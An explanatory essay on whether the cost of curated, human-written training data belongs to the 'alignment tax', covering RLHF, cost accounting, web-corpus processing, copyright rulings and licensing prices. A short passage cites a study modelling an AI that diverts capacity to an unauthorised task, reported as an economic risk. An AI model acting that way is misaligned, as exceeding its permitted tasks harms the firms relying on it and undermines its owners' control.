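# The cost of curated, human-written training data as an alignment tax

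## What is an alignment tax, and how does training data enter it?

An alignment tax is the extra burden of building an AI system that behaves as people intend, compared with building an equally capable one that does not. The burden can be money, months of delay or abilities that the finished system lacks. Some of the money goes to people who write, rate, select or license the text from which the system learns. If that share is large, only a few firms may be able to afford a safe system, but this is much less of a concern if the share is small or the text would have been worth buying anyway.

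### How developers train a language model, and on what

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, often trillions of tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word), and predicts each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning this way, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training teaches it to answer. This stage uses much less text, which developers choose much more carefully.

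A developer can get text in four ways. Scraping means copying it automatically from the web or other sources without paying the authors, though crawling, storage and cleaning still cost money. Licensing means paying a publisher, a forum or another rights holder for existing text. Commissioning means hiring people to produce new material, which the industry calls annotation and which includes grading and labelling as well as writing. A developer can also have a model write the text and pay mainly for computing. Pretraining has relied mostly on scraped text because no other source provides as much. Commissioned work is used mainly in post-training.

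Some of that commissioned work consists of demonstrations, which are answers a person writes for the model to imitate. Preference data instead records which of two answers a rater judged better. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on warfarin, a blood thinner. One answer reads "Yes, ibuprofen is a common painkiller and safe for most adults." The other warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. The rater picks the second answer, and the question, both answers and the choice become one entry in the dataset.

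Raters cannot judge every answer a model gives, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It assigns each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer B to answer A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)), so if B scores two points higher, the rater should pick it about 88% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

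### Christiano's tax and Leike's three taxes

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, though the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *alignment tax* dates the talk to April 2020. Christiano credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the Forum page, he distinguished two responses. One is to get the relevant companies and governments to pay the tax, and the other is to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Hiring physicians to rate answers is an example of paying the tax, while finding a cheaper source of equally good ratings would reduce it.

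An overview slide in Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019) separates making AI aligned from making it competent. The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on the post that the tax applies only to the alignment branch. Spending that only makes a system more capable is therefore not part of the tax, whichever team's budget it comes from.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the start of 2023. One is the performance tax, the ability a model loses when it is aligned. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general test suite minus its score after safety training. Leike preferred to measure the loss by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If the aligned model must use T% more computing when it answers to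 regain the old score, the tax is T%. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%.

Human data can itself cause such losses. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on human judgements of helpfulness from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by the AI developer Anthropic. The model's alignment score rose from 61.64 to 65.40, but its average over five general tests fell from 76.86 to 71.51, with the steepest drops in following instructions and in school mathematics. Training on a random selection of the data raised the alignment score nearly as much, to 64.80, and lowered the test average only to 74.77. The model had already been through post-training, so these figures measure the effect of a further round, but they do show that a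 developer can pay for human ratings and end up with a less capable model after training on them.

The alignment tax seems to depend on model size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, summarises earlier experiments in which RLHF reduced the ability of models below about 10 billion parameters and improved that of models with 13 and 52 billion. The Llama model, at 8 billion, falls in the range that lost ability. General tests also fail to detect some losses. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) collects findings that RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied, and that the model's stated confidence becomes a worse guide to its accuracy as post-training proceeds.

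A development tax is the money and effort spent on aligning a model. Leike includes researchers' time, computing, the code for RLHF, and hiring, managing and paying labellers. Payment for human data is also part of this tax, and so are licence fees, to the extent that a developer buys the text to make a model better behaved. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds how complex a method is to implement, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt methods that fit their existing training pipeline.

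Leike roughly guessed that all these items together came to 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system. Leike also thought that most of this cost would stay about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, which would make it hardest for the smallest developers to afford. Canale found a less extreme pattern in small models that classify text. The computing needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Canale's measurements don't test Leike's guess about labour, because they cover computing rather than wages and classifiers are very different from chatbots.

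A time-to-deployment tax is a delay in releasing a model. Leike lists the steps in order: collecting prompts, collecting demonstrations, training on them, collecting comparisons, training reward models, running the reinforcement learning, and human evaluation. The sequence took about nine months for GPT-3 and later took three, because the team could reuse much of the data and code. People do the work in several of these steps, so slow annotation delays a release as well as costing money. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date.

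How much tax a developer can bear depends on the market and on the size of the cost being taxed. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a rival. But a very high tax may matter little if it applies to a small cost. If alignment work would cost 1% of a system's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. Leike had in mind AI systems that do alignment research, but the same arithmetic applies to data. Paying eleven times the usual price for text adds little to the total if text is a very small share of the budget.

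### The tax as a difference

In money, the tax is a subtraction:

T = C(aligned) − C(unaligned)

C(aligned) is the cost of the aligned system, and C(unaligned) is the lowest cost at which a competent developer could build an unaligned system of equal capability. If alignment training lowers capability, C(aligned) includes the cost of restoring it.

Both "aligned" and "unaligned" are hard to define. "Aligned" needs a standard. In Canale's version, the standard is a test and a tolerated rate of violations, and the tax is how much of a stated resource a given method needs to bring a model to that target. A stricter target will generally mean a higher tax. The unaligned system is harder to define because it is mostly hypothetical. The proper comparison is with a system whose developer did all the post-training that makes a model useful, which would also have involved buying human data, but skipped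 whatever serves only to make it safe. A raw pretrained model is too unhelpful to count as equally capable.

When a rater chooses between the two ibuprofen answers, a single fee pays for a judgment that rewards both correct pharmacology and caution. Economists call this a joint cost, meaning one expense that yields two products, as a sheep's feed yields both wool and mutton. The invoice doesn't show how much of the fee paid for safety.

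Suppose a developer has a budget of $10 million for human data. It spends $5 million on mathematics and programming answers that only make the model more capable, and $2 million on ratings of how the model refuses requests for help with fraud or weapons, which only improve its behaviour. The remaining $3 million buys answers from physicians and lawyers that do both. A developer who cared only about capability would spend $8 million (5 + 3), and one who cared only about behaviour would spend $5 million (3 + 2).

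| Rule | What counts as the cost of alignment | Calculation ($ million) | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | What the developer would save by dropping the alignment goal | 10 − 8 | $2 million |
| Stand-alone | What the data would cost if alignment were the only goal | 3 + 2 | $5 million |
| Proportional | A share of the total, in proportion to the two stand-alone costs | 10 × 5/(5 + 8) | about $3.8 million |

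The incremental rule applies the difference formula to data, so it is the one to use when asking whether safety puts a developer at a disadvantage. However, it charges only $2 million to alignment and $5 million to ability, leaving the $3 million of shared spending unassigned. Stand-alone charges count the shared spending twice and add up to $13 million, but they suit a buyer who already has the ability, such as a university group that only wants to make a capable free model safer. Proportional charges add up to the actual total of $10 million, which is convenient for accounts, but the split depends on the unit used, and counting hours or answers instead of dollars would change it.

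The incremental figure also depends on the rival's options. Suppose an unaligned rival could get the same medical and legal ability from model-written answers for $1 million, while the careful developer still needs the human experts. The rival now spends $6 million, and the tax doubles to $4 million. A cheap substitute for human data raises the tax if it works only for ability, and lowers it only if it also works for alignment.

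### Could the tax be negative?

An aligned system may also earn more. Writing R for revenue, the net tax is the extra cost minus the extra earnings:

Net tax = [C(aligned) − C(unaligned)] − [R(aligned) − R(unaligned)]

If alignment adds $2 million in costs and $3 million in sales, the net tax is minus $1 million, and a developer would pay for alignment out of self-interest.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from September 2024, offers RLHF as an early example of a negative tax. It argues that the leading developers all adopted RLHF because it made their models more useful, and that GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than the base model from which OpenAI made it. In the comments, one reader doubted that the model would have been less capable if raters had been told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm, and added that users experience refusals as a drawback. Another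 held that money spent on alignment is still a tax if it would have bought more capability elsewhere. The essay's defense in the comments was that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, far beyond refusals. That is true, but it doesn't show that the tax was negative, because an unaligned rival would also be trained for usefulness and would share most of the gain over the base model.

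The better argument for buying safety data is that it can raise the developer's revenue. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. The agencies bear the loss when a chatbot gives bad legal advice. Extra safety data makes such accidents rarer and lowers the agencies' costs, so the provider can charge higher fees even if it has no liability of its own. Because those fees capture only part of the gain, the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry. Safety data could then save the industry more than it costs and still be a net cost to the developer who buys it. Tsoy assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

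*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a similar gap. A firm loses profit when its AI diverts capacity to an unauthorised task, so the owner has a reason to pay for alignment. But if the diversion also harms other firms, private investors may not count the full loss.

### The argument from data to concentration

The claim that data costs restrict who can build safe AI has three steps:

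1. Curated data, which people write, rate, select or license for pay, costs more than scraped or model-written data.
2. Curated data makes models better aligned.
3. Therefore only rich firms can build safely.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. The extra cost must be large relative to a developer's other expenses, especially computing, or it will not exclude anyone who can already afford the computing. The data must also improve alignment more than cheaper substitutes can, not just more than using no such data. Finally, each developer must bear the cost separately. If one firm pays for a dataset and publishes it, every other developer can use it at almost no cost. Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, for example, are free to download.

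## What does scraped text cost, and what would its authors have been paid?

To judge whether curated data is expensive, we need to know what scraped data costs. It has no posted price. A developer pays for the computing and labour that turn raw web pages into training text, and may later have to pay the copyright holders.

### From web page to training text

Few developers have to crawl the web themselves. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has been copying web pages since 2007 and publishes the copies in periodic snapshots. Anyone may use them for free, even commercially, as *CORTEX* (2026) notes in describing its own web corpus. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also run their own crawlers, which takes considerable resources and expertise. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets,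 turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 15 trillion tokens of English text.

A program must first extract the main text from each web page's code, which also contains menus, cookie notices and advertisements. Common Crawl offers a ready-made plain-text version, but the FineWeb team found too many menus in it. They instead extracted text from the raw pages with an open-source tool called Trafilatura, and small models trained on 28 billion tokens of that text did clearly better than those trained on the same amount of Common Crawl's version.

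Extraction costs very little. *FLUX* (2026) reports a trial of the extraction tool Resiliparse on 10,000 Common Crawl files. It took 6.63 hours on a rented server and yielded 54.6 billion tokens of English, or about 41 billion words. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the server would cost about $13, or 0.03 cents per million words. Trafilatura, another extraction tool, is roughly eight times slower, according to a comparison that *CORTEX* cites, so it would cost about 0.25 cents per million words.

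The next step is filtering. The FineWeb team used a blocklist to remove adult sites, a small classifier to keep only English, and rules to discard repetitive or garbled pages. About 36 trillion tokens remained. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, puts the cost of rule-based filtering for 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents at $11,300 for about 1,030 server hours, or four and a half cents per million documents.

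The web also repeats itself a great deal. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus drawn from snapshots taken between 2013 and 2024, in which removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Near-copies are harder to find, because comparing every page with every other would take far too long. Penedo and colleagues used a shortcut called MinHash. A program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. If two documents match on all eight fingerprints in any group, the program treats them as duplicates and keeps only one. For two documents that have a share s of their five-word runs in common, the chance of a match is

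1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 77% when s is 0.75 and 5% when s is 0.5, so the program catches most near-copies but few pages that are merely similar.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. When the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens survived, and models trained on them were little better than models trained on text with no duplicates removed. In one old snapshot, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% removed and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. The team therefore removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, and further filtering reduced this to 15 trillion.

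Finding this out cost more than running the programs. The team trained over 70 test models to compare recipes, using an estimated 80,000 hours on H100s, the Nvidia chips then standard for AI training. At an assumed $3 an hour, the experiments cost $240,000, or about two cents per million words of the finished corpus. Salaries probably cost more. Paying all eight authors $300,000 each for a full year's work on FineWeb, likely an overestimate, would add 21 cents per million words. Later developers avoid these costs because Hugging Face released the corpus under a permissive licence.

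### What copyright adds to the bill

US law allows people to copy protected work without permission if the copying is a "fair use". Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two judges in the same California court applied this test to language models, two days apart. Both ruled for the developer on training, but they disagreed about whether competition from AI-written books should count against fair use.

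Three authors brought the first case, against Anthropic. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that training on their books was fair use, because it served a very different purpose from reading them and because nobody alleged that the company's chatbot, Claude, gave users copies. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library. Alsup held that this was not fair use, and that paying for the same books later would not undo the harm.

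Starting in 2024, Anthropic did pay for books. It spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print copies, often second-hand, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Alsup ruled this lawful because each scan replaced a copy the company already owned. The order gives no price per book. Assuming a book has 70,000 words and costs $20 to buy and scan, the text would cost about $290 per million words. This is over a thousand times the cost of processing web text, even when that cost includes the generous salaries, but none of the money has to go to an author if the book is second-hand.

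In the second case, thirteen authors sued Meta. About two-thirds of the text for Meta's first two Llama models had come from Common Crawl, but the company's engineers especially wanted books, which are well written and stay coherent over long stretches. Meta first tried to license them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Publishers mostly did not hold the necessary rights, which belonged to individual authors, and only one publisher proposed a price. Meta gave up on licences after confirming that LibGen, a pirate library, held most of the works certain publishers were offering.

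In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the thirteen authors suing it had argued their case badly. He thought that a model trained on books could flood the market with competing ones, and that this "market dilution" would often make such training illegal, but the authors offered no evidence of it. The ruling binds only those thirteen, so other authors may do better. It also left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to other users while downloading them.

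The judges did agree that authors cannot count lost licence fees for training as harm to their market. If those fees counted, no use could be fair, because every use that someone might have paid for involves a lost fee. An author who wants to be paid for training therefore has to show some other harm, such as lost book sales.

So far, the large cost has come from piracy. On 20 July 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to a settlement in which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 each, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*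 (2026).

At 70,000 words a book, the settlement comes to 4.4 cents a word, or about $44,000 per million words. Anthropic paid it to settle claims over how it had acquired the books, and Alsup had already found the training lawful, so this figure is not the price of training data. Buying one copy of each book at $20 would have cost the company less than $10 million. Still, the settlement is large compared with the cost of computing. Even spread over a whole corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it adds $133 per million words.

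Commissioning new text doesn't remove the legal risk either. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos to train an AI search tool for lawyers. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Developers buy this kind of expert annotation for post-training. But the writers took many of the questions from headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by editors at Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. The trial court found that the memos had copied 2,243 headnotes.

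On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that Ross's copying of Westlaw headnotes was not fair use. Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. It was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

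Commentators dispute how far the ruling reaches. The court noted that the ROSS tool was not generative and only retrieved passages from existing court opinions. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, nevertheless sees a warning for chatbot developers in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. From the other side, Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there are very few ways to express the idea. The ruling seems a poor guide to novels, since few people use a chatbot in place of a particular novel. It is more worrying for a developer who trains on a medical or legal reference work and then sells answers to the same questions, and such works are an obvious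 source for anyone who wants careful, accurate answers.

Authors and news publishers are also suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Their combined cases were still pending in November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a post from the same group. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) suggested that piracy might become an issue in those cases too, although OpenAI had destroyed at least two of the book datasets it had used for training.

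Legal risk affects the alignment tax only if it differs between the aligned developer and the unaligned one, which it doesn't if both scrape the same text. Suppose the aligned developer pays $100 million for licensed books, the most that Meta discussed, while the unaligned one downloads pirated copies and has a 10% chance of having to pay $1.5 billion. The licences then cost $50 million less than the expected liability of $150 million. If the chance is 2%, the expected liability falls to $30 million and the licences cost $70 million more. Either developer could also buy and scan print books, which under Alsup's ruling avoids both the licence fee and the liability for piracy.

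### Websites that block crawlers

Website owners can also try to keep crawlers out, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers that should stay away. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) notes that a growing number of sites use the file to block the main AI developers, but it also cites evidence that AI companies routinely ignore these requests. The file can't stop a crawler from copying the page.

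A developer who obeys these requests loses access to new text more than to old text, because Common Crawl's earlier snapshots remain available. *CuraWeb* uses only snapshots from 2024 and earlier. Blocking should therefore raise the cost of recent news and forum posts first. Obeying puts a developer at some disadvantage to a rival who does not. That disadvantage comes from respecting website owners' wishes, and it belongs in the alignment tax only if the resulting model also behaves better.

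### What it would cost to have the text written

None of the money spent on processing goes to the people who wrote the web pages. Kandpal and Raffel, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, estimated what it would cost to pay them, based on the cost of hiring people to write the same amount of text from scratch. To keep the estimate low, they assumed the writers would type 30 words a minute, with almost no time for thought, research or editing, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median legal minimum wage across 167 countries.

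For a corpus the size of FineWeb, the sum goes like this:

- 30 words a minute × 60 minutes = 1,800 words an hour
- $3.85 ÷ 1,800 words = about $0.0021 a word
- 15 trillion tokens × 0.75 words per token = about 11 trillion words
- 11 trillion words × $0.0021 a word = about $24 billion

The typing would take about 6 billion hours, which is more than three million people working full time for a year.

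Kandpal and Raffel applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They compared the estimated cost of each model's text with what the model had cost to train, counting hardware, energy and, where they had the figures, engineers' pay. The text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. The text would also have cost more than 10% of annual revenue for eight of the ten model-training organisations they examined, and more than the entire annual revenue of three.

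The ratios depend as much on the price of computing as on the value of writing. If a developer halves the computing needed to train on the same text, the ratio doubles, though the writers have done no more work. The dollar totals are more informative, but they depend heavily on the assumed wage. Kandpal and Raffel mention that pay for annotation ranges from about $1 to $50 an hour. At those wages and the same typing speed, the corpus would cost from $6 billion to about $310 billion.

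Writing also takes much longer than typing. The fifteenth edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica has about 40 million words and cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing, which is $0.80 a word. By the typing method, it would have cost $85,560. At $0.80 a word, 11 trillion words would cost about $9 trillion. This is surely too high for the web as a whole, since most web pages never had an expert author or an editor, but the low estimate may fall far short for the best text.

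| Source of text | Basis of the figure | Cost per million words |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, test models only | 80,000 chip hours at an assumed $3 | $0.02 |
| FineWeb, with salaries | Eight people for a year at an assumed $300,000 | about $0.23 |
| Print books, bought and scanned | An assumed $20 for 70,000 words | about $290 |
| New text, at typing speed | $3.85 an hour, 1,800 words an hour | about $2,100 |
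| Anthropic's settlement | $1.5 billion for 482,000 books of an assumed 70,000 words | about $44,000 |
| New text, at Britannica's cost | $32 million for 40 million words | $800,000 |

### What the replacement cost leaves out

The $24 billion estimate counts some writing many times over. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that Common Crawl copied in ten different snapshots can appear ten times in the corpus. The repetition may help a model learn, but the author wrote the page only once. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all the snapshots, about 4 trillion tokens were left. At the same rate, those would cost about $6.4 billion.

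A developer who had to pay by the word would also buy fewer words. Kandpal and Raffel cite experiments in which training on the same text four times worked almost as well as training on new text throughout, so the developer could buy less than 4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. A buyer could also be selective. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the most educational 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb, did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and replacing that text would cost about $2.1 billion at the minimum-wage rate. Good educational writing would cost far more than that to commission, but the example shows that nobody would rewrite the whole web. Kandpal and Raffel propose research on how to divide a fixed budget between text and computing.

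The replacement cost also doesn't measure what authors would accept. Someone who wrote a blog post ten years ago, for pleasure or to attract customers, does no new work when a model learns from it. If they lose nothing by being copied, they might gladly accept less than the $4 the method assigns to a 2,000-word post. Others would refuse at any price, or ask for much more because they expect the model to compete with them. All thirteen authors in the Meta case said they would be open to licensing their books. Their price would depend on the sales they feared losing and on what they thought Meta could afford, and only loosely on how long the books had taken to write.

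A text is worth no more to a buyer than the extra cost of doing without it. Alsup made a similar comparison when he considered how Anthropic could have trained Claude without books. It would have had to spend more on staff writers, on engineers to improve poor examples, and on electricity for further training. He gave no figure in the order. The value of a single book is even harder to measure, since the direct method is to retrain the model without it and see how much worse the model gets. Researchers have approximations that need less computation, but Kandpal and Raffel consider them either too slow for large models or too inaccurate to decide who gets paid.

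The replacement cost is not an estimate of the alignment tax either, because a developer who cared only about capability would need the 11 trillion words as much as a careful one. If a law forced both to pay the authors, building any large model would become much more expensive, but the difference between the two developers' costs would change only if the careful one needed more or better text.

### Do developers owe the authors anything?

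Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should pay the people who wrote their training text. Developers already pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and their models would not work without the writing either. They then sell products that can compete with the writers. Some publishers and platforms have negotiated licences, but the great majority of the people whose text was used have received nothing.

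The usual reply is that a model learns from text much as a person does. Kandpal and Raffel give the example of a software engineer who reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to speed up their company's software, and gets a promotion. The engineer owes the blogger nothing. Alsup similarly compared the authors' complaint about competition to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books, and held that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition.

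Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in very little time, far more than the few books a child who learns to write may produce in a lifetime. He also wrote that if books are as necessary as AI companies claim, the companies will find a way to pay for them, even though they say paying would stop the technology. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and the full $24 billion would be only 2–5% of that.

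Chhabria seems right that scale matters. The engineer in the example doesn't harm the blogger, who would probably be delighted if a million engineers read the post. But a model that answers questions about Rust may leave the blog with no visitors. This is an argument for compensating authors for their losses, which have little to do with typing time. A novelist whose readers want books by that particular writer may lose nothing, while the writer of a gardening guide could lose most of their income, even if both books took a year to write. The effort behind a text is a reason to respect it, but the example of the engineer and the blogger shows that effort alone doesn't create a debt.

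Authors need not be paid by typing time. One research direction Kandpal and Raffel suggest is studying other ways to pay them, such as royalties, which would give authors a share of what a model earns. Developers would avoid an enormous upfront payment, and authors would receive more if the model succeeded. However, authors would be hard to find and pay, because web pages rarely identify them in machine-readable form and hardly ever include payment details.

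## What do licences for existing text cost?

Since 2023, AI developers have paid some owners of books, news archives and forum posts for permission to use their text. The few public prices imply less than a tenth of a cent a word for forum posts, about seven cents a word for books, and perhaps more for news. However, a growing share of the money pays for using articles in chatbots' answers rather than for training data.

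### How sellers charge

The simplest licence sets a price per item. In November 2024, the book publisher HarperCollins agreed to let Microsoft train on non-fiction titles for $5,000 each, half of which goes to the author, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026). The contract limits how much of a book the model may reproduce word for word. Pricing per item works best when the items have similar value and one company can sell on behalf of many authors.

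Large deals more often have a flat fee, which gives the buyer access to an archive or a continuous feed for a set time. Most owners keep the right to sell the same text to others. News Corp, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, instead gave OpenAI an exclusive licence, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think exclusivity raised the price. News Corp takes part of its fee as credits for OpenAI's services. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and make it harder for News Corp to switch to another AI supplier.

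The sums below come from the same paper, except for Meta's payments to News Corp. Those come from *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Seller | Buyer | Text | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title |
| News Corp | OpenAI | News archive and current articles | Over $250 million for five years |
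| News Corp | Meta | News | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| Reddit | Google | Users' posts and comments | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes and sports coverage | $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | Magazine archives | At least $16 million a year |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | Academic journals and textbooks | About $10 million |

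Other buyers pay each time they use an article. When someone asks a chatbot about today's news, its software can search for relevant articles and add their text to the model's prompt, so that the model can answer from them. This is called retrieval. The software can record which articles it used, and the buyer can pay for those. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the articles have not trained it.

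ProRata, a start-up that makes an AI search box for publishers' websites, has promised publishers half the advertising revenue from its answers. It divides the money by each publisher's share of each answer, according to the Reuters Institute. If an answer earns 10 cents and 60% of it comes from one newspaper, that newspaper gets 3 cents. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who tracks licensing deals, said in September 2026 that as far as he knew ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has set aside $42.5 million to divide among publishers by use, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

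### From fees to a price per word

The HarperCollins price is the easiest to convert to a price per word. If a book has 70,000 words, $5,000 comes to about seven cents a word, or $71,000 per million words. The $5,000 is 250 times the assumed $20 cost of buying and scanning a print copy, and more than thirty times the cost of paying someone the median minimum wage to type the same number of words. It is also about 60% more than Anthropic paid per book to settle the piracy claims.

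Reddit's text is far cheaper. Suppose its users write 2.5 billion posts and comments a year, with an average of 30 words each:

- 2.5 billion × 30 words = 75 billion words a year
- $60 million ÷ 75 billion words = $0.0008 a word, or $800 per million words

This is less than half the cost of minimum-wage typing, and the price is even lower if Google can also use older posts. Reddit can sell the text so cheaply because its users wrote it for free.

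News Corp's price per word depends on how much of its archive is counted. Suppose its newspapers publish 1,000 articles a day of 600 words each. That figure seems plausible for a group of newspapers, because the Associated Press, a news agency with 230 locations, produces about 5,000 items a day, including photos and video, according to Digiday.

- 1,000 articles × 600 words × 365 days × 5 years = about 1.1 billion words
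- $250 million ÷ 1.1 billion words = about 23 cents a word

Adding 25 years of older articles at the same rate raises the total to 6.6 billion words and lowers the price to about four cents a word. Both figures overstate what OpenAI paid for training data, because a news licence can also cover the use of articles in live answers.

At HarperCollins's price, the $100 million that Meta once discussed spending on book licences would cover 20,000 titles, or 1.4 billion words. A web corpus of 11 trillion words would cost about $800 billion at that price and $9 billion at Reddit's. Even with the discount that a buyer on that scale would surely negotiate, licensed books are too expensive to do more than supplement scraped text in pretraining. They could supply a much larger share of the smaller datasets that developers use later in training.

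### Two lists of deals

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 data deals from press reports, announcements and company filings, and checked them against existing lists. OpenAI is the buyer in 24. The researchers found no price for 57 of the deals. Six share revenue with the people who made the data, and of those, only HarperCollins's has a public amount.

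The other 15 deals with a known price add up to $677.3 million, an average of about $45 million. The median is $25 million. The average is higher mainly because News Corp's contract with OpenAI makes up 37% of the total. The total includes all five years of that contract but only one year of Reddit's. About $179 million of it paid for images and patient records rather than text.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, of Open Data Labs, also relied on announcements, filings and media reports. The August 2026 version of their paper has a diagram of who sold to whom in 78 deals and a table of details for 24 major ones. Only 7 of the 24 pay the original creators. Among the text deals, HarperCollins pays its authors half, and the French newspaper *Le Monde* passes 25% of its AI revenue to its journalists, a share they won through their union. According to Jia and colleagues, Reddit had made $203 million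 from data licences by early 2024 and paid none of it to the users who wrote the posts.

Averaging the 24 deals would be pointless, because many of them are not licences. The table includes Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of 49% of Scale AI, an annotation company, Anthropic's book settlement, and the free Common Crawl corpus. Jia and colleagues also include four pending court cases, such as the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI. Some prices also differ between the two lists. Wiley, an academic publisher, earns $44 million in one and $23 million in the other, perhaps because the lists cover different contracts.

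Even a cleaned-up list would give a misleading average, because the deals with public prices are not typical. Jia and colleagues warn that many contracts are confidential and that the ones they found lean towards large, American and English-language deals. A listed company has good reason to tell investors about a $250 million contract, while a trade magazine that licenses its archive for $50,000 probably won't announce it. The average public deal is therefore probably larger than the average deal overall. Public prices per word aren't necessarily higher than usual, though, because a very large archive can be cheap per word, as Reddit's is.

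The lists also leave out text that nobody paid for. Developers tend to pay owners who have something unusual to sell or who can afford to sue, and they scrape most other text for free. The average deal is therefore a poor guide to what they would pay for an ordinary web page. Owners who turned down every offer are missing too, and they presumably wanted more than those who signed.

### Why there is no market price

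Buyers can't judge a dataset without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they can copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. Owners therefore show very little before a sale, and buyers have to guess at the quality.

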